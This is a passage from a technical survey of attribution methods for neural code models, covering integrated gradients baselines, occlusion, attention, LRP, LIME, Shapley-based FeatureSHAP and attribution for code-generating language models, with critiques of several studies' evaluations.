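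For each faulty program, Gupta and colleagues searched other students' correct solutions to the same exercise. Their baseline was the solution whose whole-program embedding, computed by the network, had the highest cosine similarity to that of the faulty program. The baseline should be similar because integrated gradients divides the change in output among all the differences between the two programs, including harmless ones such as a different loop style. They used 100 steps and ranked the lines by the average score of their nodes.

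The comparison goes position by position through the encoded trees, so an extra declaration in the correct program can shift later nodes. Identical statements then no longer line up and may receive scores. A statement that the student forgot has no node to score, so Gupta and colleagues counted the line before the gap as the buggy one.

To locate the actual bugs, they compared each faulty program with a corrected version by the same student and kept pairs that differed in fewer than five lines. This gave 2,136 programs with 3,022 buggy lines. For programs with several bugs, they applied different subsets of the corrections and reran the tests to see which lines caused which failure. The table shows the share of programs for which each method ranked at least one buggy line in its top 10, top 5 or top 1.

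| Method | Top 10 | Top 5 | Top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.33% | 57.49% | 20.29% |
| Ochiai, all passing tests | 79.43% | 57.63% | 26.57% |
| Tarantula, all passing tests | 78.74% | 54.59% | 21.46% |
| Ochiai, one passing test | 77.98% | 54.93% | 15.67% |
| Tarantula, one passing test | 66.53% | 31.47% | 0.41% |
| Textual difference from a correct program | 43.00% | 8.42% | 0.00% |

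Ochiai and Tarantula run the program and compare the lines executed in failing tests with those executed in passing ones. Integrated gradients did about as well at ranking buggy lines in the top 10, without running the program. But the programs average only 25 lines, and ten lines picked at random from a program of that length would include a given buggy line 40% of the time. Ochiai with all passing tests was clearly better at naming a single line, so it would be more useful to a student who looks at only one.

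Textual differencing is the most informative comparison for the choice of baseline input because it also used other students' correct programs. Its poor results suggest that the network helped separate harmful differences from harmless ones.

All these percentages refer to 1,449 of the 2,136 programs in the evaluation set. Gupta and colleagues looked for bugs only where the network had correctly predicted that a program would fail a test, which excluded the other 687 programs. The network predicted failure for only 54.48% of the 7,557 pairs of a faulty program and a test it fails, although its accuracy on validation data was 96%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of nearly correct programs, all paired with tests they fail. Accuracy rose to about 72% when they added tests that the same programs pass. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper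 objected that in a real system the excluded programs would be misses. If they are counted as misses, the method found a bug in the top 10 for 1,164 programs, or 54.5%, and in the top 1 for 13.8%. Gupta and colleagues compared the method with Ochiai and Tarantula only on the 1,449 programs, although those two don't depend on the network's predictions.

The slides for the published version, Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2019), *Neural Attribution for Semantic Bug-Localization in Student Programs*, give the same figures but show a maximum followed by an average where the earlier text describes two averages. If the maximum is over a node's embedding entries, it can ignore negative scores and change the ranking of the lines, so anyone repeating the study would have to try both. The slides also list the need for a reference solution as a limitation. A course with hundreds of correct answers to every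 exercise can easily supply one, but most software has no second version that does the same job. The NeurIPS reviewer asked how well the method would work with less similar programs, and its usefulness outside the classroom depends on the answer.

*WELL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later did better on the same programs without a baseline input. It fine-tuned CodeBERT to predict test results and ranked lines by the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. It found at least one bug in the top 10 lines for 85.58% of the 1,449 programs and in the top line for 29.05%, ahead of Ochiai on both. CodeBERT is a far larger model with extensive pretraining, so the improvement may come more from the model than from the scoring method.

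### Checking whether all-zero embeddings are neutral

Han and colleagues used all-zero embeddings as the baseline for all eight of their models and, unusually, checked the choice. They wanted a neutral baseline, one for which the model shows no sign of recognising anything. In clone detection and code search, the output should be close to zero when one program consists of zero vectors, and in classification, all 104 classes should have equal probabilities.

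| Model | Mean clone probability (standard deviation) | Mean search similarity (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.2466 (0.377) | 0.3596 (0.203) |
| Transformer | 0.0200 (0.059) | 0.1727 (0.158) |
| TBCNN | 0.0000 (0.000) | 0.0489 (0.050) |
| AutoenCODE | 0.1065 (0.020) | 0.3149 (0.016) |
| code2vec | 0.1679 (0.199) | 0.0937 (0.165) |
| code2seq | 0.0143 (0.105) | −0.0235 (0.196) |
| GGNN | 0.0004 (0.017) | 0.0000 (0.000) |
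| ASTNN | 0.0272 (0.132) | 0.0742 (0.076) |

Han and colleagues concluded that the all-zero input is generally neutral for every model in all three tasks. That is fair for TBCNN and GGNN, but hard to accept for the LSTM. Its mean clone probability is 0.2466, but the standard deviation is 0.377, so some of the probabilities are much higher. For any probability $p$, $2p^2 - p$ is at most 0 if $p \le 0.5$ and at most 1 otherwise, so its average can't exceed the share of pairs with a probability above 0.5. Here that average is $2(0.377^2 + 0.2466^2) - 0.2466 \approx 0.16$. The LSTM therefore classified a program of zeros as a clone of at least about 16% of the real programs.

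Completeness still holds in those cases, but the scores explain the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, not the prediction itself. If the detector gives a real pair a clone probability of 0.9 and gives 0.8 when zeros replace one of the programs, the scores add up to only 0.1. Code highlighted according to these scores would explain almost none of why the probability is as high as 0.9.

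For classification, Han and colleagues averaged the outputs for the all-zero inputs and used a chi-square test to compare the averages with a uniform distribution. The p-values were 0.9999 for the transformer and 1.0000 for the other seven models. They wrote that uniformity can't be rejected because these values exceed 0.95. The usual rule is to reject when the p-value is below 0.05, but uniformity isn't rejected under either rule. The more basic error is to treat a failure to reject uniformity as evidence for it, since a test with little power rarely rejects uniformity even when it is false.

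This test may have had no power at all. The chi-square test is meant for counts, such as the number of programs assigned to each class, and the description suggests that Han and colleagues applied it to mean probabilities. If $p_c$ is the mean probability of class $c$, the statistic becomes

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{104} \frac{(p_c - 1/104)^2}{1/104} = 104\sum_{c=1}^{104} p_c^2 - 1$$

The chi-squared statistic can't exceed 103, which it reaches when one class has all the probability. With 103 degrees of freedom, the test rejects at the 5% level only when the statistic is above about 128, so no output could have failed it.

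| Mean output for the all-zero program | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 104 classes | 0 | 1.0000 |
| 70% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 50 | 1.0000 |
| 75% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 58 | 0.9999 |
| 100% on one class | 103 | 0.48 |

With counts, 1,000 programs all assigned to one class would give a statistic of 103,000 and a clear rejection of uniformity. The reported p-values also look wrong for counts. Even random draws from a uniform distribution give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so eight p-values of 0.9999 or more would be extremely unlikely.

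On this reading, the transformer's p-value is evidence against neutrality. A value that rounds to 0.9999 corresponds to a statistic between about 56 and 59, which requires one class to have more than half of the mean probability. The other seven models' values of 1.0000 don't show whether the baseline is neutral, because they are consistent with both a uniform output and one with 70% on a single class. Reporting the largest class probability for the all-zero input and comparing it with 1/104, or about 0.01, would have answered the question without a test.

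## Other ways to score the parts of a program

Integrated gradients needs a baseline input and the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to language models don't usually let customers compute. Several other attribution methods work without one or both.

### Removing one part at a time

The simplest alternative is occlusion, also known as leave-one-out. It removes one part of the program, runs the model again and uses the drop in output as the part's score:

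$$\text{score}_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the program without part $i$. The user needs a number to compare, such as a class probability, but doesn't need access to the network's internals. Scoring a program with $n$ parts takes $n + 1$ forward passes.

The user still has to choose how to remove a token. They can delete its text, replace it with a mask token or, as You, Zeng and colleagues did in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), leave it in place but block the other tokens from using it. This choice is a milder form of the baseline problem, since the rest of the program is unchanged. Occlusion's main weakness is redundancy. If either `for` or `%` is enough for the classifier, both score 0.

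### Attention weights

A transformer already computes numbers that look like attribution scores. In each self-attention layer, every token has three vectors, known as its query, key and value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

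The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' query, key and value vectors, $d$ is the length of a key, and each row of $O$ is a weighted average of the values. If the weight from `return` to `%` is 0.6, the value of `%` makes up 60% of the average that updates `return`. One forward pass yields all the weights, without gradients or a baseline, but the user must be able to read the model's internals. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, so the user must also pick a layer or combine several. Attention rollout combines layers by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers.

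The output also depends on the value vectors and on the layers between the attention layers, which attention weights leave out. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds that attention weights don't refer to any particular class. A classifier has the same attention weights for `reverse_digits` whether the class being explained is "reverses digits" or "tests for palindromes".

The best-known dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions concerned text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights didn't correlate strongly with gradients or occlusion scores. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights, which meant that very different highlighting could accompany nearly the same prediction.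 Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search had treated each input separately. A real network uses the same parameters to compute its weights for all inputs, so training might never produce a network with the altered weights. This objection weakens the argument from altered weights, but attention weights still describe only part of the computation.

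### Passing the output back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, covers the whole network. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. Each neuron's share is proportional to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a neuron's value of 8, and the neuron has a relevance of 4, the inputs get 3 and 1. In general,

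$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_iW_{ij}}{\sum_k x_kW_{kj} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, except for what $\varepsilon$ and the network's constant terms absorb, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes. The scores therefore roughly add up to the output itself, not to a difference from a baseline.

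This rule suits sums, but attention multiplies $A$ by $V$, and both depend on the input. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), from 2022, treats $A$ as a constant and assigns all the relevance to $V$. AttnLRP assigns half to each, then passes $A$'s half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Both methods need access to the network's internals and about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, however long the program is.

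In 2024, Achtibat et al. tested AttnLRP on Llama 2 by replacing tokens in film reviews. They compared the model's output when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens first and when they replaced the lowest-scoring tokens first. A larger gap between the two indicates a better method. You et al. later measured how well the same methods' scores correlated with occlusion scores on BERT.

| Method | Gap, Llama 2 | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews |
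|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

You et al. treat occlusion as the reference and conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. But occlusion is hardly a neutral standard, because of how it handles redundant tokens. In their removal test on the short reviews, AttnLRP reached a gap of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for CP-LRP and 0.78 for occlusion. Occlusion measures the effect of removing each token alone, which may not give the best order for removing many.

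Their other objection, which doesn't depend on occlusion, is that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, as older versions of LRP do. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If a network computes it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP gives $x_3$ half the relevance and splits the rest between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, the scores are (12, 6, 6). *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore the encoding of token positions. Positions matter a great deal in code, where `a - b` and `b - a` contain the same tokens but mean different things.

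Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, applied attention weights, AttnLRP and integrated gradients to detectors for C and C++ functions. They added up the token scores on each line, rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1, and measured the overlap with the lines that developers had marked as vulnerable. The table shows results for detectors trained and tested on the BigVul dataset. F1 measures how well they classify whole functions. A perfect score is 1 for both overlap and F1.

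| Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a vulnerability drive most of the predictions. In one supporting example, the vulnerable line calls `strcpy`, but CodeBERT, trained on the Devign dataset, gives a high score to a line with `memcpy`. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, 766 contain `memcpy` and only 36 contain `strcpy`.

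The low averages are weaker evidence, because any score on other lines lowers the overlap measure. In a 20-line function with one vulnerable line, a method that gives this line 1 and every other line 0.3 gets an overlap of $1/(1 + 19 \times 0.3) \approx 0.15$, even though it ranks the right line first. The paper's attention formula also appears to contain an error. It adds up the weights from each token to all the others, which total 1 in every set of weights, so all tokens would score the same. The implementation presumably adds up the weights each token receives.

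### Removing many combinations of parts

LIME (2016) creates altered versions of a program by removing several parts at random, and records the code model's output for each version. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Each part's score is its coefficient in the linear model. LIME needs only the code model's output, and the user chooses how many altered versions to run.

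The weighting can change the scores considerably. For the classifier that needs either `for` or `%`, there are four programs to fit, and the output is 0 when both tokens are missing and 1 otherwise. If all four programs count equally, each token gets a coefficient of 0.5. If a program with one token missing counts 1/9 as much as the original, and the program with both missing counts 1/81 as much, each coefficient falls to 0.1. With still more weight on the original, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores, which are both 0.

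Shapley values use fixed weights to average the change that a part makes when it joins each possible set of the other parts. *Genshin* (2024), which uses them to score the tokens of text classifiers, gives the formula, here in slightly different notation:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

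Suppose a prompt for a code-writing model consists of a function signature and a docstring, which describes the function in words. Let $v$ be the similarity between the code the model writes when given all, some or none of these parts and the code it writes from the full prompt. In this example, $v$ is 0 for an empty prompt, 0.2 for the signature alone, 0.6 for the docstring alone and 1 for both.

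| Order | Signature adds | Docstring adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signature first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Docstring first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The Shapley values add up to 1, the total change. Occlusion gives 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2 because the two parts together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Unlike integrated gradients, Shapley values depend only on inputs in which each part is fully present or fully absent. They therefore give `for` and `%` 0.5 each under both $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1^3x_2$, while integrated gradients gives different scores for the two functions.

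The exact calculation for $n$ parts needs $2^n$ model runs, about a trillion for 40 parts, so practical versions take samples. KernelSHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that yield Shapley values. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SHAP library uses at most $2n + 2048$ samples by default, or 2,128 for 40 parts. The paper's own tool asks the language model for ten answers per sample and uses the share that meets a chosen condition, such as containing "no", so it doesn't need the model's probabilities.

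### What removal does to code

Removing a token from a program usually stops it from parsing, whereas a film review usually stays readable without one of its words. Without `while`, the loop in `reverse_digits` starts with `(n > 0) {`, which is not valid C. A model that reads syntax trees may get no tree. A model that reads tokens still returns a number, but the change in its output may partly reflect the broken syntax, which was probably rare in its training data. LIME and Shapley values make this problem worse because they often remove much of the program at once. Replacing `%` with `/` keeps the code valid, but the score then measures the difference between `%` and `/`, not the effect of removing `%`. Removing whole statements avoids many syntax errors, though without `int r = 0;` the rest of the function uses an undeclared variable.

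Identifiers cause a different problem because they recur. The name `n` occurs five times in `reverse_digits`, so deleting one occurrence hides little from the model, and all five may score low even if the model relies on the name. Renaming all five at once leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but the resulting score measures the effect of the name, not of the variable's role in the calculation.

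When a tokenizer splits a name, adding up the scores of its fragments gives a different result from treating the name as one part. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if `reverse`, `_digits` and `%` are all present. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the name gets 2/3 and `%` gets 1/3. If the whole name is one part, the name and `%` each get 1/2. Both answers are valid, but anyone who compares scores across programs has to define the parts the same way each time.

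The choice of parts also affects how well an explanation predicts the model's behaviour. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, a user first scored whole sentences of a prompt about a restaurant, then split the important sentences into phrases. The fidelity score, based on how the output changes when high-scoring parts are removed or restored, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

### FeatureSHAP

FeatureSHAP scores larger parts of a prompt or program, which its designers call features. Vitale and colleagues released it in December 2025 and published the study in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2026. The method is for language models that people can use only by sending text and reading the reply.

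For code generation, GPT-4.1-mini splits the prompt into segments such as a summary, a detailed requirement or the function signature. A check confirms that the joined segments reproduce the prompt exactly. For code summarization, where the input is a function, the Tree-sitter parser splits it into its header and top-level statements. `reverse_digits` would have four features: the header, the declaration of `r`, the whole `while` loop and the `return` statement. The parser always gives the same split, but GPT-4.1-mini's most common split appeared in only 86% of ten runs per prompt on average, and in 20% for the least stable prompts.

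FeatureSHAP then removes features, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. It compares code using CodeBLEU, which looks at word sequences, syntax trees and data flow, and summaries using BERTScore, which compares embeddings. The score therefore measures how much the output changes, not whether the code still works. For example, the requirement to ignore letter case may score low if it adds only one short call to the program, even though the program fails without that call.

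Vitale and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-4.1-nano. The models generated code for 1,140 prompts from BigCodeBench and summarized 846 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. The researchers inserted an irrelevant feature into each input, either a nonsense sentence or a feature from another input, and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. A good attribution method should give the inserted feature a score near 0 out of a total of 1. The table shows the range of mean scores over the four models and two tasks.

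| Method | Nonsense sentence | Feature from another input |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.049 | 0.009–0.035 |
| TokenSHAP, added up per feature | 0.041–0.102 | 0.049–0.123 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked for scores | – | 0.014–0.031 |
| Random scores | 0.161–0.194 | 0.146–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 in every case. But the way Vitale and colleagues ran the method makes this result much less impressive. FeatureSHAP takes its sampling scheme from TokenSHAP, which Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, designed for single tokens. It subtracts the average similarity of outputs without a part from the average similarity of outputs with it. Even with every combination included, this weights all combinations equally, which gives what game theorists call the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value. Vitale and colleagues also set the sampling ratio to 0, so the only shortened prompts were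 those with one feature missing. If $s_{-i}$ is the similarity after removing feature $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these similarities, the score before normalisation becomes

$$\varphi_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar{s} - s_{-i})$$

This ranks features the same way occlusion does. In the two-part example, the signature gets −0.4 and the docstring +0.4, whereas their Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.7. Vitale and colleagues also write that they left out inputs with more than 12 features so that they could compute exact Shapley values. However, the averages they report in their comparison of computation, seven combinations per prompt and about five per function, are consistent with occlusion.

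With this setting, FeatureSHAP is almost certain to pass the test. Removing the inserted feature restores the original prompt, and the selection of cases guarantees the same output. The similarity is then 1, the maximum, so no feature can score lower. TokenSHAP removes one token of the inserted text at a time, and the selection doesn't guarantee the same output for the prompt that remains. The design of the comparison therefore favours FeatureSHAP.

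FeatureSHAP takes less computation than TokenSHAP, which needed about 142 altered prompts per code generation task. With GPT-4.1-nano, each TokenSHAP explanation took 51 seconds and cost $0.015, while each FeatureSHAP explanation took 15 seconds and cost $0.002.

Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that low scores for irrelevant text don't make the other scores correct, so they also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven industry professionals. Each participant rated the faithfulness and usefulness of six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's outputs from 1 to 5. The overall median was 4 for both ratings in both tasks, although one code generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the most highlighted parts were also the most important to the output. They couldn't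 see what the model relied on, so their answers measure plausibility. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

The table compares the methods for an input with $n$ parts.

| Method | Access needed | Model runs | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Internals | 1 forward | Weight that a token receives |
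| LRP and AttnLRP | Internals | About 1 forward, 1 backward | Share of the output |
| Occlusion | Output | $n + 1$ | Drop when one part is missing |
| LIME | Output | Chosen by the user | Coefficient in a local linear fit |
| Shapley values | Output | $2^n$, or fewer with sampling | Average change over all orders |
| FeatureSHAP, as tested | Generated text | $n + 1$ | Rescaled change in the text when one feature is missing |

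## Attribution when the model writes code

A classifier reads a whole program and returns one answer, so the score for that answer is the obvious thing to explain. A language model writes a program by predicting one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Explaining a generated function can therefore mean several things, and the same attribution method gives a different result for each.

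### One function, three questions

Suppose a user asks for "a Python function that adds up the even numbers in a list", and the model writes this:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            total += x
    return total
```

The `0` after `==` makes the function add up even numbers, since a `1` there would select the odd ones. A developer might ask what made the model predict `0`. Much of the answer lies in the code before it, because `x % 2 ==` leaves few plausible tokens and the function's name contains `even`. The developer might instead ask which words of the prompt led to the `0`, given the code already written, or which led to the function as a whole.

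A small example with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. Let $a$ be 1 if the prompt contains "even", and let $b$ be 1 if the function's name does. Suppose either is enough to make the model write `0`, so the output for `0` is $a + b - ab$. The output for `even` in the name is just $a$, because only the prompt can suggest it. Integrated gradients, with a baseline input that lacks the word, then gives these scores:

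| Question | "even" in the prompt | `even` in the name |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the next token, `0`? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Which prompt words explain `0`, with the code before it fixed? | 0 | No score |
| Which prompt words explain the whole function? | 1 | No score |

With the code fixed, "even" scores 0 because the name already supplies the same information. For the whole function, the usual output is the log-probability of the generated text, which is a sum over its tokens:

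$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the code before token $t$. In the simplified example, the word "even" gets a score of 1 for the name and 0 for the token `0`. A developer who saw only the middle row might conclude that the model had not used the word.

### Stating the question

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores for a generative model should state five choices, which together make up an "attribution contract".

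| Choice | Options for the example |
|---|---|
| Score to explain | Logit, log-probability or probability |
| What stays fixed | Nothing, or the code before the `0` |
| Output | The `0`, or the whole function |
| Generation process | One token after another |
| Parts that can receive scores | Prompt tokens only, or generated tokens too |

The method leaves each fixed part in the model's input at its real value. The generation process is on the list because some language models don't write from left to right. Masked-diffusion models start from a sequence of masks and fill it in over several rounds, so a user can also ask in which round the model settled on a particular token.

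Nguyen uses "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading next-token scores as an explanation of the prompt's role. For example, a model might call a library function that doesn't exist, even though the prompt includes the library's documentation. The next-token scores may be highest for an import line that the model itself wrote. The documentation may still have played a part, because the scores divide credit between it and the import line. Scoring only the documentation, with the generated code fixed, might reveal a misleading passage that the user could correct.

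Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, to measure how much attribution generated tokens receive on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. The baseline input was all zeros, and the answers had at most 16 tokens. By absolute value, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The other 36% went to tokens that mark the parts of the conversation, much of it to the marker at the start, which draws attention whatever the text is about.

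Nguyen's question-answering prompts contain no code, so applying these results to code is an inference. The generated share may well be larger for a program, which is usually longer than 16 tokens and keeps reusing its own names.

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeQ, a method for finding which earlier tokens explain a model's next-token prediction in code. CodeQ starts with an empty context and repeatedly adds the earlier token that most raises the probability of the token being explained, until the model makes its original prediction again. In one example, the tokens that explain an `else` include `if`, `self` and a line break. CodeQ can choose both prompt tokens and generated tokens, so it is hard to interpret a prompt word's absence from the explanation. In the `sum_even` example, CodeQ would pick one of the two occurrences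 of "even" and stop, since the other adds nothing.

CodeQ also explains a fine-tuned version of the model rather than the original. Language models rarely process text with many tokens missing, so Khati and colleagues first fine-tuned their small code-completion model (110 million parameters) on code with tokens randomly dropped.

### The choice of score

Nguyen also changed only the score, keeping the model, the prompt and the target token the same. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token, and a softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of `0` and $p_j$ its probability, the gradients are related by

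$$\nabla \log p_j = \nabla z_j - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_j = p_j\,\nabla \log p_j$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all tokens' logits. Suppose `0` and `1` share nearly all the probability, and `==` raises both logits equally. Then `==` gets credit for the logit of `0` but almost none for its log-probability, while a word that raises only the logit of `0` gets credit for both. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p_j$. This doesn't affect the ranking at any single point, but $p_j$ changes along the path of integrated gradients, so points where the model is more confident of `0` count for more.

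| Change | Rank correlation of prompt tokens | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit to log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit to probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability to probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Generated tokens scored to generated tokens fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Changing the score reordered the prompt tokens at least as much as changing the question did, as measured by rank correlation. So two tools could highlight quite different words for the same `0` just because one explains its probability and the other explains its log-probability.

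Some of the reordering may come from numerical error, because completeness fails badly on this model. Its output can jump when the choice of subnetworks changes along the path. Suppose the output is 0 until one such change halfway along the path, and 1 after it. The gradient is 0 at every sampled point, however many steps are taken, so the scores add up to 0 although the output rose by 1.

Freezing the choice of subnetworks narrows the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. At 200 steps, it did so on 57 of the 60 questions. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models also gave large, erratic gaps. A programming error is unlikely to have caused these gaps, since the same code matched a linear model's exact scores to within 0.001%.

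Nguyen compared these results with those from Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model. It sets the order in which it fills positions during generation, so the order can't change along the path. Steerling-8B's gap fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256. But the two models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the generation process.

The scores can still rank tokens usefully when they don't add up to the change in the model's output. Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores and compared the effect with removing them in random order. The attribution ranking did better for 91% of the target tokens, and for 78% when the test restored tokens instead. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is a low standard, but a user who rejected every incomplete set of scores would have discarded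 many that met it. Because of the gap, an impossibility theorem about complete, linear attribution methods does not apply to integrated gradients on this model.

### Scoring the old code or writing new code

To test an explanation of a whole function, Nguyen recommends changing the prompt and measuring the probability of the original function. Letting the model write a new function answers a different question. Removing "even" from the prompt makes the original text of `sum_even` less probable, with most of the drop in the function's name. A new function would probably have another name and no `if`.

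FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues' method, relies on newly generated code, but generated text reflects changes in probability unevenly. When the model always picks the most probable token, a drop in that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the output unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can replace the token and change the code that follows.

In one test, Vitale and colleagues inserted nonsense sentences into prompts and kept only the cases where the output stayed identical. For code generation, that left 127 to 395 of roughly 990 cases, depending on the model. An irrelevant sentence therefore changed the generated code in about 60% to 87% of prompts, although the change could be as small as a renamed variable. The score for a real requirement may partly reflect the same sensitivity to any edit.

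### Prompts for algorithm design

In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a prompt matter when a language model writes optimization algorithms. Their program gives the model the best algorithm so far, prompts it to refine that algorithm or invent a different one, and keeps the result if it performs better. They applied AttnLRP to six open models on five problems. This method passes a logit back through the layers to the input.

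For each generated code token, Huang and colleagues scored every token in the full context but kept only the scores of prompt tokens. They took the absolute values of these scores, scaled them to add up to 1 and averaged them over all the code tokens. The table gives the average score per prompt token, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Example code | Strategy instruction | Task description | Example's performance |
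|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the example code and the strategy instruction have the strongest influence in all six models, but the table supports this for only three. In the other three, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, the task description ranks above the strategy instruction.

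Averaging per token also favours short parts. If the one-sentence strategy instruction has 10 tokens, it gets about 2.5% of the total in Gemma 3 27B, while an example algorithm of 300 tokens gets about 31%. The scaling also hides the role of the generated code. If earlier generated tokens account for 90% of a prediction, the prompt's 10% is scaled up to 100%.

Follow-up experiments provide better evidence that the example code matters. Searches that started from different algorithms progressed differently. On six continuous optimization problems, removing the best of five example algorithms cut the median performance from 1.0, the best possible value, to about 0.4. On seven problems with binary variables, the median stayed high. The effect may be partly because a good example gives the model good code to copy. The low attribution scores for the example's reported performance need a similar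 test, such as changing the number in the prompt and checking whether the model writes different code.

### Following influence through the generated code

Discarding the scores of generated tokens loses any influence that reaches the output through them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this influence with CAGE. For each generated token, CAGE uses any ordinary attribution method to score the influence of every earlier token. It then replaces negative scores with 0 and scales the rest to add up to 1. The scores form a graph with arrows from earlier tokens to later ones.

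Suppose the scaled scores for two tokens of `sum_even` are as follows:

| Generated token | "even" in the prompt | "list" in the prompt | `even` in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `even` in the name | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| `0` | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A method that keeps only direct influence gives the two prompt words 0.2 and 0.1. CAGE passes the name's 0.7 on to the words that produced the name, so "even" gets $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.83$ and "list" gets $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.17$. If $A$ is the table of scaled scores for all tokens, the total influence is

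$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. The sum ends because tokens can influence only later ones. To explain several tokens together, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$.

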